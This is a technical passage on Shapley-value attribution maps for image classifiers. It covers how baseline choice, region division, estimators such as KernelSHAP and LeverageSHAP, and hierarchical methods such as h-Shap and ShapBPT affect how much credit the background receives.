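The map then explains the photo relative to the chosen collection. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) give an example from image search in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*. They asked why a system judged two pictures of guitar players to be similar. The map highlighted the guitar when there was no comparison image. When they used a picture of a guitar as the comparison, it highlighted the player, because the guitar no longer distinguished the two results. Likewise, an analyst who tests for background reliance by filling wolf photos with pieces of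 other wolf photos will mostly replace snow with snow, so photos of other classes make a better collection.

### Inpainting

A generative model can fill the hidden region with scenery that fits the visible parts. The result looks more natural than a grey patch, but it can restore the cue that the analyst wanted to remove. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Back to the Baseline* with the husky and wolf problem. If the classifier relies only on snow and the analyst hides the snow, the model generates new snow and the score stays the same. If she hides the dog, the model covers it with snow too, which adds evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues conclude that inpainting is suitable only when the classifier doesn't rely on the background, but the analyst is trying to find out whether it does.

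The opposite error, crediting a region the classifier doesn't use, is also possible. Suppose a classifier recognises trains by the locomotive alone. When the locomotive is hidden and the rails are visible, the generator may paint a locomotive on them. Revealing the rails then raises the "train" score, so the rails get credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states more generally that when two features always occur together, Shapley values with independent fills and with fills that depend on the visible parts can differ by any factor.

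### The outline of a hole

When a test removes the animal and shows the classifier only the background, the hole left behind reveals the animal's shape. The same problem can occur in Shapley calculations. Blacking out all of a bird's superpixels leaves a silhouette of the bird, which the classifier may still recognise.

This leak moves credit from the object to the background. Suppose a photo has only two regions, bird and background. The "bird" logit is 0 with both hidden, 6 with only the bird visible and 8 with both visible. Without the leak, the logit with only the background visible would be 1. The background's Shapley value would then be the average of 1 − 0 and 8 − 6, or 1.5, and the bird's would be 6.5. If the hidden bird's black silhouette raises the background-only logit to 4, the background's value rises to 3 and the bird's falls to 5. The background's share doubles from 19% to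 38%, although the classifier uses the background no more than before.

The leak is probably strongest with such a two-way division. With 50 superpixels, few random combinations hide the whole bird while showing everything around it. Hiding a margin around the object or using a coarse grid makes the outline less exact. To test for the leak, the analyst can black out a bird-shaped area in a photo without a bird and check whether the "bird" score rises.

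### Missingness bias

Even a hole with a meaningless outline can change the prediction, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. They blacked out a growing number of 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photos. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), began to predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which make some sense for a picture full of black squares. In one example, it labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were blacked out.

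The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the image hidden, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the original object. The dataset's mean colour, random colours and noise gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it, and very large squares also reduced it somewhat. SLIC superpixels did not solve the problem, since removing 50 of them from images that had more than 130 still strongly affected ResNet-50.

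Shapley methods run the classifier on thousands of images with some regions hidden. If hiding any region pushes the score towards a wrong class such as "crossword puzzle", then revealing any region helps the correct class, and irrelevant background can receive positive credit.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a medical case. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant areas, it predicted "healthy", with the tumour still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class k on masked images (q_k) and on intact ones (p_k):

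bias = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

If the network predicts "tumour" for 50% of intact scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. Part of this kind of shift can be legitimate, because some masks cover the tumour. However, Sridhar and colleagues report that the skew persisted when they did not mask the central areas most likely to contain the tumour.

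Ren and colleagues looked for patterns in the masked images, meaning sets of regions that affect the score jointly, beyond the effects of their smaller subsets. A bird's forehead, eyes and beak might form one. A good baseline should break the patterns that involve a hidden region without creating new ones. Several black patches, for example, might create a new pattern if they formed a line. Ren and colleagues added up the strength of all patterns in the masked images, subtracted the amount in pure noise, and divided by the strength in the original images. A lower result is better, and a result above 1 means that, even after the subtraction, the masked images had more pattern strength than the originals.

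| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Fill that depends on the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Ren and colleagues trained the learned baseline to suppress patterns among small numbers of regions, so its lead on this measure is unsurprising. They used only 20 images from each collection. Black did far worse than the mean on digits and somewhat better on photos, so neither is a safe default. The learned baseline also gave less credit than black, mean and blur did to areas far from the object. Ren and colleagues regard credit to those areas as noise, but they had no independent evidence that the networks ignored the background.

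### Reducing the bias

Vision transformers let an analyst remove regions without a baseline. These networks cut the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues instead keep the tokens and mask the attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, so that visible patches receive nothing from hidden ones.

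Dropping tokens removed most of the bias in Jain and colleagues' tests. The small transformer kept predicting flatworm, or the similar class sea slug. Blacking out pixels biased the transformer less than it biased ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did.

In another experiment, researchers covered the people in 21,634 everyday photos with black boxes and checked whether the predictions for other objects stayed the same. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the transformer's. An analyst who tested only ResNet-50 might conclude that it used people as context, but some of the change probably came from the black boxes themselves. The two networks may also differ in how much they use people as context.

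Superpixels fit poorly with this method because they do not follow the patch grid. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that a hidden superpixel touched. A square region 32 pixels wide that is misaligned with the grid touches nine patches, which cover 2.25 times its area. Hiding background at the edge of an object would therefore remove part of the object too. Regions made of whole patches avoid this, but their outlines are coarser.

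For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues retrained the model on images with half the squares blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. However, the retrained network is a different model and may rely on the background more or less than the original.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and replace its logits z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked images agree with the prediction on the intact image. On medical images, this often left less bias than attention masking or even retraining, and it improved LIME and SHAP rankings for brain scans. If b is the same for every masked image, it cancels out of the differences between logits, so only W, or separate corrections for different amounts of masking, can change a Shapley map of logits. The correction is also fitted to predict "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may reduce the credit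 given to regions that matter.

### How much the map changes

Jain and colleagues measured how much LIME explanations depend on the baseline colour. They used eight colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. For ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours matched barely better than two random rankings. The transformer's explanations were identical because regions were hidden from it by dropping tokens, which involves no colour. KernelSHAP relies on the same kind of masked images as LIME.

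Ren and colleagues show with a small calculation that changing the baseline can change the sign of a Shapley value. The model's score is (p − 2)(q − 3), which equals 1 for the input p = 3, q = 4. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, each variable gets a Shapley value of 0.5. With a baseline of 1 for both, p gets −1 and q gets 0.

The supplement to *MorphoSHAP* compares six baselines on photos and satellite images, averaged over three networks.

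| Baseline | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Image mean | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Uniform noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of baseline, except for black, and attribute black's poor result mainly to unfamiliar-looking satellite images. The order of the other five baselines depends on the measure, with the image mean scoring best on insertion and white scoring best on deletion. Each map was tested with the same baseline used to make it, so a better score may reflect an easier test rather than a more accurate map.

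Picard and colleagues studied this effect of the test. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, using 11 baselines, and the ranking changed considerably with the baseline. Rankings by insertion score changed less, but about 80% of that score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The earlier comparisons of segmentation methods by these scores have the same weakness.

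They also found that, among the 11 baselines, those that removed more information, measured by the fall in the logits, produced images further from the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's features. For most of the baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even when the baseline filled the whole image. An analyst can quickly check for this by running the classifier on the baseline image before calculating any Shapley values. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image that brings the network's last features close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data, but the image has to be made separately for each network.

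*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the baseline is not a fault in itself, because different baselines suit different questions. But a Shapley value is incomplete unless the researcher states the value function, including the baseline and the type of score. It is sensible to calculate a background share with several baselines, at least one of them very different from the background. If the night sky behind the owl gets 3% of the credit with a black baseline and 40% with a grey one, the 3% is no evidence that the classifier ignores the sky. The 40% might be caused by the strange grey area, so the analyst would need to try a real daytime sky.

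## Computing Shapley values for image regions

Once the analyst has chosen the regions, the baseline and the type of score, she can measure the score v(S) for any set S of visible regions. The effect of revealing one region depends on which others are visible. Revealing the grass might raise the "cow" logit by 3 when the cow is hidden, but by only 1 when the cow is visible. The Shapley value averages a region's effect over all these situations. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's earnings, so researchers call the regions players and a set of visible regions a coalition.

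### The formula and its properties

For an image with n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the regions in S appear before i when the regions appear one at a time in random order. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one region, and 1/3 for the coalition with two. The second bracket is the change in the score when region i joins the coalition.

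*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* lists the four properties that Shapley used to characterise this rule. No other rule has all of them. For image regions, they are:

- Efficiency: the values of all regions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the intact photo minus the score of the fully hidden one.
- Symmetry: two regions get the same value if they change the score equally in every coalition that contains neither. A small patch of snow gets as much as a large one if the classifier responds to both alike.
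- Dummy, or null player: a region gets zero if revealing it never changes the score.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each region's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Because Shapley values are additive, the analyst can get the map for the difference between the "wolf" and "husky" logits by subtracting the "husky" map from the "wolf" map, instead of computing it separately. Likewise, the map for a score averaged over several baselines is the average of the maps for each baseline.

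Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced KernelSHAP, also stress consistency. If classifier A responds to a region at least as strongly as classifier B in every coalition, the region's value for A is at least as high as for B. They also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They told 52 people a story in which three men together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men answered five, four and none, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers matched these much more closely than they matched other methods' attributions.

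However, a background can receive credit even if the classifier does not depend on it, meaning that the score would be the same without it. Similarly, the man with four correct answers gets $2, but the group would have earned $5 without him.

### A worked example

Suppose a photo has two regions, the object and the background. The logit is 0 with both hidden, 4 with only the object visible, 2 with only the background visible, and 5 with both visible. There are two orders in which the regions can appear:

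| Order | Object adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|
| Object first | 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Background first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The values add up to 5, and the background's share is 30%.

Suppose the background is snow, and the analyst divides it into k patches. Any one patch raises the score as much as all k together. The object raises the score by 4 if it comes before every patch and by 3 otherwise. In a random ordering, it comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), so its Shapley value is 3 + 1/(k + 1).

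| Patches of snow | Object | Each patch | All patches | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 36% |
| 9 | 3.10 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 38% |
| 49 | 3.02 | 0.04 | 1.98 | 40% |

The share rises towards 40%, although the classifier and the photo stay the same. Meanwhile, the value of each patch shrinks. With 49 patches, each has about 1% of the object's value, so someone looking at the map would probably conclude that only the object matters.

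The background's share can also fall. If the classifier responds to the snow only when all k patches are visible, the object's value is 4 − 1/(k + 1), and the background's share drops from 30% towards 20% as k increases. The sum of the patches' values does not depend on how the background is divided if the score is one amount for the object plus another for the background.

The Shapley values of small background regions can add up to a different total from the value of the background as a single player. Treating the object and the background as two players takes only four runs of the classifier, but removing the object leaves a hole in its exact shape, which can itself raise the score. Owen values, a two-level variant of Shapley values, keep a group's total equal to its value as a single player. An analyst can also report both the sum and the single-player value. A large gap between them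 suggests that the object and the background affect the score jointly.

### The cost of exact values

An image with n regions has 2ⁿ coalitions, and computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every one. At 1,000 images per second, this takes about a minute for 16 regions, about 17 minutes for 20, and roughly 36,000 years for 50. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast exact method works for every value function.

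Permutation sampling is the simplest approximation. The analyst draws a random order, starts from the fully hidden image, reveals the regions one by one, and records how much the score changes at each step. She repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each region. The first and last images are the same for every order, so an order of 50 regions needs 49 new images, and 2,000 images are enough for about 40 orders.

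Each image in this procedure provides information about at most two regions, the one just revealed and the one revealed next. Kolpaczki and colleagues instead write the Shapley value as the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden, so every masked image updates one of the two averages for every region. They prove that, for a given budget, the variance of their method, SVARM, grows at most logarithmically with the number of regions, whereas the bound for permutation sampling grows linearly.

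### From LIME to KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the values at once by regression. It is a modification of LIME, the method behind the maps in the husky and wolf experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME's procedure for images as follows:

1. Choose at random how many regions to keep and which ones, and grey out the others.
2. Run the classifier on the masked image and record the probability of the class.
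3. Give the masked image the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original photo and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. After many repetitions, select K regions with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to these K regions. Its coefficients are the attributions.

For the guitar photo, Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10. In 2016, each explanation of the Inception network took them about ten minutes.

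Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights and its penalty on the number of regions are arbitrary choices, and that the resulting attributions can violate efficiency or consistency. They prove that a linear fit recovers the Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses the weights

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the linear model to match the scores of the fully hidden image and the intact photo exactly. With ten regions, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME gives the most weight to images that resemble the original. KernelSHAP gives an image with one visible region as much weight as an image with one hidden region.

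Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the calculation in a form that an analyst can follow step by step:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photo and on the fully hidden image to get v(N) and v(∅).
2. Draw random coalitions with probabilities proportional to π(S). With 50 regions, about 23% of the draws show exactly one region or hide exactly one, and fewer than 1% show exactly 25.
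3. For each coalition, build the masked image and record its score.
4. Find the values φ_i for which v(∅) plus the values of the visible regions comes closest to the recorded scores, measured by the sum of squared differences. The values must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The fit needs no further weights, because the draws already follow them.
5. Colour every pixel of a region according to the region's value, usually red for positive and blue for negative.

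In the example with two regions, the object alone scores 4 and the background alone scores 2. These are the only coalitions besides the empty and the full one. Without the constraint, the best fit would be 4 and 2, but these add up to 6 instead of the required 5. Subtracting 0.5 from each to meet the constraint gives the Shapley values, 3.5 and 1.5.

DIANNA's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP*, which uses handwritten zeros and ones, shows typical settings. It requests about 200 regions and runs the network on 1,000 masked images, only about five per region, replacing hidden regions with black. The area around the digits is already black, so masking it changes nothing and it cannot receive credit. This makes the tutorial a poor template for testing background reliance.

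LIME did about as well as KernelSHAP in Pihlgren and Främling's tests, but KernelSHAP's values add up to a known total, so the fraction that falls on the background is meaningful.

### Error and the number of masked images

Covert and Lee prove that the variance of a slightly modified, unbiased KernelSHAP falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of masked images. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many masked images. The original KernelSHAP followed the same rule in their experiments. They recommend the original because its bias was negligible and its variance was much lower than that of the modified version.

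To decide when to stop sampling, the analyst makes several small independent estimates as she goes and uses their spread to calculate the standard deviation of each region's value. She stops when the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest values. If it is still 4% after 1,000 images, she can expect to need about 16,000.

Random error distorts a background share more than it distorts the map, because the share counts only positive values. Suppose a classifier ignores the background, so all 40 background regions have a true value of zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. About half of the background estimates will be positive, and these will add up to about 0.8. If the positive values on the object add up to 4, the background share will be 17% instead of zero. With four times as many images, it would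 still be about 9%.

Paired sampling reduces the error without increasing the total number of classifier runs. For every coalition, the analyst also runs the classifier on the opposite image, in which the visible regions are hidden and the hidden ones visible. Covert and Lee found that pairing let KernelSHAP reach the same accuracy with about a ninth as many samples on average, although the gain ranged from 2.5-fold to 14-fold across their four datasets, none of which contained images. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) tested pairing on a ResNet18 image classifier with 14 superpixels. With 1,590 masked images, pairing lowered KernelSHAP's mean squared error from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, a smaller gain that is about the same as using 2.4 times as many images without pairing.

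Pairing works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of opposite images, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. In the example with two regions, the object's value is half of (4 − 2) + (5 − 0), or 3.5. The average score of two opposite images does not affect the result, and pairing stops it from adding noise to the fit. The *PolySHAP* paper proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same values as a paired fit with a separate term for every pair of regions. These values are exact if the classifier's score contains no joint effects of three or more regions.

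### Comparing estimators

Newer estimators either draw the coalitions differently or fit a more flexible model. LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws every coalition size equally often, so with 50 regions only 4% of the draws show only one region or hide only one. PolySHAP adds terms to the regression for the joint effects of several regions. OddSHAP keeps only the largest joint effects of an odd number of regions, since those of an even number cancel out of the Shapley values. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the scores and then corrects for the trees' errors.

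In their two papers, Fumagalli and his co-authors compared these methods on 30 ImageNet photos per classifier. They used few enough regions to run the classifier on every coalition and calculate the exact Shapley values. All the regression methods in the table used paired sampling, and the entries are mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Estimator | ResNet18, 14 superpixels, 1,590 masked images | Vision transformer, 16 patches, 1,705 masked images |
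|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 10 | 12 |
| SVARM | – | 5.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| PolySHAP, joint effects of up to three regions | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| OddSHAP | – | 1.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.2 | 1.0 |

RegressionMSR was the most accurate in both cases. For the transformer, its squared error was one-twelfth that of permutation sampling, so its typical error was about 3.5 times smaller.

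The ranking changes with the number of players. Compared with permutation sampling, SVARM had half the squared error on the 16 patches but about 17 times the squared error on an artificial problem with 60 players, despite its better theoretical bound. A likely reason is that permutation sampling compares two images that differ in only one region, so most of the variation between images cancels out, while SVARM compares averages over unrelated images.

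The tree-based method's advantage may also depend on the model. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), its mean squared error over eight tabular datasets was 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ for KernelSHAP. *Verified SHAP* (2026) tested the estimators on neural networks, using a new method that calculates exact values for problems previously too large. LeverageSHAP again did better than KernelSHAP, but the tree-based method's accuracy varied widely between datasets. On this evidence, paired LeverageSHAP seems the safest choice for a photo with 50 superpixels, though none of these comparisons used an image with that many regions.

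*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that, for n regions, on the order of n log⁴ n images are enough for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP. Going from 50 to 250 regions raises the KernelSHAP limit about 20-fold and the LeverageSHAP limit about 10-fold. These are upper limits with unknown constants, so an analyst can't use them to calculate how many images to run, but they suggest that five times as many regions may need more than five times as many images.

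### Joint effects of object and background

A Shapley map has one number per region and no separate entry for interactions between regions. For all three classifiers below, the object has a Shapley value of 3.5 and the background has a value of 1.5, so their maps are identical.

| Classifier | Logit, object only | Logit, background only | Logit, both | Joint effect | Loss when the background is hidden |
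|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 5 | +3 | 3 |

For classifier A, the example used above, the object and background provide partly duplicate information. Classifier B adds them up as two independent cues. For classifier C, the background alone contributes nothing, but C recognises the object with confidence only when the background is also visible. Hiding the background lowers C's score three times as much as A's, yet the background share is 30% for all three classifiers.

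The joint effect of a set of regions, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of its score that its smaller subsets do not explain:

Δ(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − Σ Δ(T), summed over all smaller non-empty sets T inside S

The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the regions involved. Classifier A's joint effect is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so each region loses 0.5. Classifier C's is 5 − 2 − 0 = 3, so each region gains 1.5. Because the division is equal, the background share also depends on the number of regions. If the background is split into nine patches and C's joint effect requires the object and all nine, the patches together receive nine tenths of that effect, and the background share rises from 30% to 54%.

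To find out how two regions i and j work together in a larger image, Sumiyasu and colleagues use the pairwise interaction:

I(i, j) = φ(i and j merged) − φ(i with j always hidden) − φ(j with i always hidden)

The first term is a group value, the Shapley value the two regions receive when the analyst always shows or hides them together. A positive interaction means that the regions strengthen each other on average, and a negative one means that their contributions overlap. The average can hide a region that raises the score when only part of the image is visible but lowers it when the whole image is. Fifty regions have 1,225 pairs, so measuring every interaction takes a lot of computation. The interaction between the whole object and the whole background needs only the four scores in the worked example.

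*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* measures the joint effect of every pair of regions in a photo of a brown bear. The photo had 247 SLIC regions. The calculation used 50,000 random orders, and every 1,000 took about an hour of supercomputer time. Seven of the ten regions with the highest Shapley values lay on the bear's shoulders. A selection that avoided regions with strong joint effects was more spread out. Its total Shapley value was 27% lower, and the total of its joint effects was 67% lower. A list of the highest-ranked regions can thus consist largely of regions that rank high because of their joint effects with one another.

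Modelling the joint effects of pairs of regions may not be enough for neural networks. The OddSHAP paper also tested an estimator that assumes there are no joint effects of five or more regions. This estimator was among the most accurate on models built from decision trees, but on the vision transformer its squared error was more than four times that of permutation sampling. The transformer's output evidently depends in part on joint effects of at least five patches.

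Sumiyasu and colleagues give an example of a background cue that a Shapley map misses. In a photo of a duck on the sea, the patches with the highest Shapley values were all on the duck. The researchers then built up the image from nothing, adding at each step the patch that raised the score most. This selected patches of sea as well as duck, and the small vision transformer reached high confidence with only a few patches visible. The sea patches may have ranked low on the Shapley map because they were interchangeable, like the snow patches in the worked example.

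Across many ImageNet photos, the transformer classified 90% correctly when given only the 4% of patches chosen by this search, compared with 25% when given the 4% with the highest Shapley values. The test favours the search, because the search chooses patches for almost the same result that the test measures. Sumiyasu and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, starting from the full duck photo and repeatedly removing the patch whose loss lowered the score most. The reversed search chose only patches on the duck. The sea helped the classifier when little of the duck was visible, but when the whole photo was visible, removing parts of the duck lowered the score more than removing parts of the sea.

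## Hierarchical, shape-based and object-level regions

SLIC and colour k-means fix the regions before the classifier first runs, so a region that mixes object and background stays mixed. Hierarchical methods start with a few large regions and divide the ones that receive a lot of credit. Other methods use shapes or whole objects, which are closer to what people see. The choice of regions affects how much credit the background can receive.

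### Owen values

Most hierarchical methods calculate Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to groups. A region can appear with any combination of regions from its own group, but regions from another group appear all together or not at all. With m groups, and t regions in the group of region i, the Owen value is

Ω_i = Σ_H Σ_S [1 / (m · C(m−1, |H|))] · [1 / (t · C(t−1, |S|))] · [ v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) ]

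Here H runs over all sets of other groups, and S runs over all sets of other regions in i's own group. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six regions in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Shapley value of region 1 involves 32 coalitions of the other regions, but its Owen value involves only eight.

Groups can contain smaller groups, which makes a tree. If every region T in the tree splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂, Rashid and colleagues calculate the value of a pixel i in T₁ with a recursive formula:

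Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ · Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ · Ω_i(Q, T₁)

Q is the part of the image outside T that is currently visible. The calculation starts with Q empty and T equal to the whole image. At each split it continues into T₁ twice, once with T₂ visible and once with T₂ hidden, and averages the results. When it reaches a region that it does not split further, it divides that region's effect equally among its pixels:

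Ω_i(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|

The choice of tree changes the background share. In the earlier snow example, the object alone gives a logit of 4, any amount of snow alone gives 2, and both together give 5. With the snow in two patches, there are several ways to group the three regions:

| Grouping | Object | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 33% |
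| Object / both patches | 3.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Object and patch 1 / patch 2 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 35% |

If both patches are in one group, the snow gets the same total as it would as a single player, however finely the analyst divides it. This no longer holds if one patch is grouped with the object.

Each split creates four new calculations and takes two runs of the classifier, so a full tree of depth d takes

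a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0

runs, in addition to those for the intact and the fully hidden image. This gives 2, 10, 42 and 170 runs for depths 1 to 4, and the cost grows in proportion to 4ᵈ. A tree of depth 4 has 16 regions, for which exact Shapley values would take 65,536 runs. But a tree with 1,024 regions would already take about 700,000.

### Rectangular splits

SHAP, the software package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, includes a partition explainer that calculates Owen values. For images, it normally halves the picture along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces in the same way until it reaches single pixels or its limit on classifier runs. It splits the regions with the most credit first, so a featureless sky may stay in one piece while a bird's head is split into many.

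According to SHAP's documentation, a group of correlated features always receives the credit it would have had as a single player. This guarantee covers only groups that are regions in the tree. These regions are rectangles, which a bird rarely fills, so neither the bird nor its background is normally such a group, and the total credit for each can depend on where the tree divides the image.

The partition explainer also accepts a tree supplied by the user. An analyst who has an object mask can make the first split between object and background, then divide each side further without changing the background's total. The disadvantage is that many of the masked images contain the object's silhouette.

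Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, proposed a faster method called h-Shap:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants, run the classifier on all 16 combinations, and calculate the quadrants' exact Shapley values.
2. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold, such as zero.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant hidden.
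4. Stop at a minimum size and give all remaining regions the same value.

An image of n pixels takes at most 16 · k · log₄ n runs, where k is the number of regions that remain at the end. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a single relevant pixel, the limit is 160 runs.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap gives the exact Shapley values if the classifier responds whenever at least one relevant piece is visible and further relevant pieces don't change its response. Malaria testing on blood smears nearly meets this condition, because one infected cell is enough for a positive result. They tested h-Shap on artificial pictures with crosses among other shapes, on blood smears, and on street scenes with green traffic lights. It located the crosses, infected cells and lights more accurately than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. It failed when the minimum piece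 size was much smaller than the target object, since the classifier can't recognise a cell from a 5-by-5-pixel piece.

The condition suits a watermark that triggers the classifier by itself, but not scenery that helps only when the object is also visible. Classifier C in the previous section uses scenery in this second way, since its logit is 0 for the background alone, 2 for the object alone and 5 for both. Once h-Shap divides a quadrant that contains only scenery, the object is always hidden, so every piece of scenery gets a value of zero and h-Shap discards it. The final map also cannot show whether the snow or the dog mattered more, because every remaining region has the same value.

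### ShapBPT

Rectangles need many cuts to follow an object's outline, and each further level of the tree requires about four times as many model runs. ShapBPT keeps the partition explainer's calculation but uses a binary partition tree, which follows the colours of the photo. Engineers originally developed this kind of tree to describe images in the MPEG-7 standard.

The algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

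dist = (squared colour range) · (area) · √(perimeter)

All three quantities refer to the region the merger would create. The squared colour range is the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, squared and summed over the channels. For example, merging two patches of sky might create a region with a range of 10 in each of three channels, an area of 2,000 pixels and a perimeter of 200. The distance for this merger is 300 · 2,000 · 14.1, or about 8.5 million. Merging a wing tip with a bit of sky might create a smaller region of 500 pixels with a perimeter of 100, but a range of 100 in each channel. The distance for that merger is 150 million, so the sky patches merge first.

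The merging continues until one region covers the whole image. The sequence of mergers, read from the top down, is the tree. The area term keeps the tree balanced, and the colour term matters most for finding objects. When Rashid and colleagues left out colour, the best overlap between the map and the object fell by 24%, compared with 4% when they left out the perimeter.

A green frog and the green leaf under it may still share a region in the upper levels of the partition tree. Unlike a colour cluster, this region can be split again, down to single pixels if necessary, but the splits use up the budget. In a balanced tree, 32 regions take 682 runs and 64 take 2,730, so a budget of 1,000 runs is enough for only 32. ShapBPT gets finer detail by splitting only the region with the largest total credit at each step.

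This adaptive splitting can hide background reliance. Suppose one large background region contains snow that raises the "wolf" logit by 1 and a fence that lowers it by 1. The region's total is zero, so the algorithm does not split it. If the object has a value of 4, the background share is 0%. With separate regions for snow and fence, the share, which counts only positive values, would be 20%. An unsplit region that crosses the object's edge causes a different error, because its credit is spread evenly over object and background pixels. However, the calculation involves no random sampling, so it avoids the noise that can inflate the background share in KernelSHAP.

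Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the partition explainer's rectangles, LIME and several gradient methods. They evaluated the methods with insertion and deletion scores and two measures of overlap with the object mask. They tested the Shapley methods with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs.

| Model | Images | ShapBPT compared with rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 574 ImageNet photos | Slightly worse insertion, better deletion |
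| Artificial linear scorer | The same 574 photos | Better at every budget |
| Swin transformer | 621 ImageNet photos | Better on all four scores |
| ViT-B/16 transformer | 593 ImageNet photos | Clearly better overall |
| YOLO11s object detector | 274 everyday photos | Better on most scores |
| Network for facial features | 400 portraits | More precise outlines of hair and glasses |
| Anomaly detector | 280 hazelnut photos | Clearly better, especially at outlining defects |

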